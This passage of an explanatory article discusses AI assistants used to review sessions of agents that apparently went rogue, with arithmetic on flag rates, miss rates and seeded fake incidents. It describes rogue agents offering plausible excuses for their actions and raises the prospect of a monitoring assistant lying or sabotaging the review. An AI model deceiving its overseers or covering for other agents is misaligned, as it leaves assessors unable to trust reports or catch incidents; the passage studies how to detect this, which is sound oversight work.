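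According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the assistants' outputs often missed important details, or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The assistants also tended to accept the rogue agents' explanations for their actions. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

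Credulity is a worse fault in an assistant than random error. An assistant that misses one session in five at random will still find most of the sessions involved in a large conspiracy. A credulous one could miss every session in which an agent gave a plausible excuse, and those may be the most serious. The investigators didn't notice their main assistant lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, though he thinks that will probably change in future investigations.

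Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. This could reduce leaks, but the assessor couldn't check a summary against documents she isn't allowed to read. She should at least test the same AI on documents she can read.

A decent assistant could still leave an assessor with weeks of reading. Suppose Larkfield has 100,000 agent sessions, 200 of which contain a real incident, and the assistant catches 80% of the incidents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions. It would flag 160 real incidents and 998 harmless sessions, so about one flag in seven would be genuine. An assessor who spent 15 minutes on each flagged session would need about 39 working days to read them all.

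The assistant would also miss 40 incidents among the nearly 99,000 sessions it passed. She would have to read about 7,400 of those sessions at random to have a 95% chance of finding even one. It would be more practical for her to write 50 fake sessions with known incidents, mix them in with the real ones, and count how many the assistant catches. If it caught 40, its miss rate would probably be between 10% and 34%, as long as the fake incidents were as hard to spot as real ones.

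Some of the fake sessions should include an agent with a persuasive excuse. She could also run the assistant twice, once on the full sessions and once with the agents' explanations removed, and read any session where the verdicts differ. If each fake session took an hour to write, all 50 would take about seven days. Adding the 39 days of reading brings the total to 46 days, but the budget allows only ten for searching sessions. The remaining 36 days would use up nearly the whole reserve.
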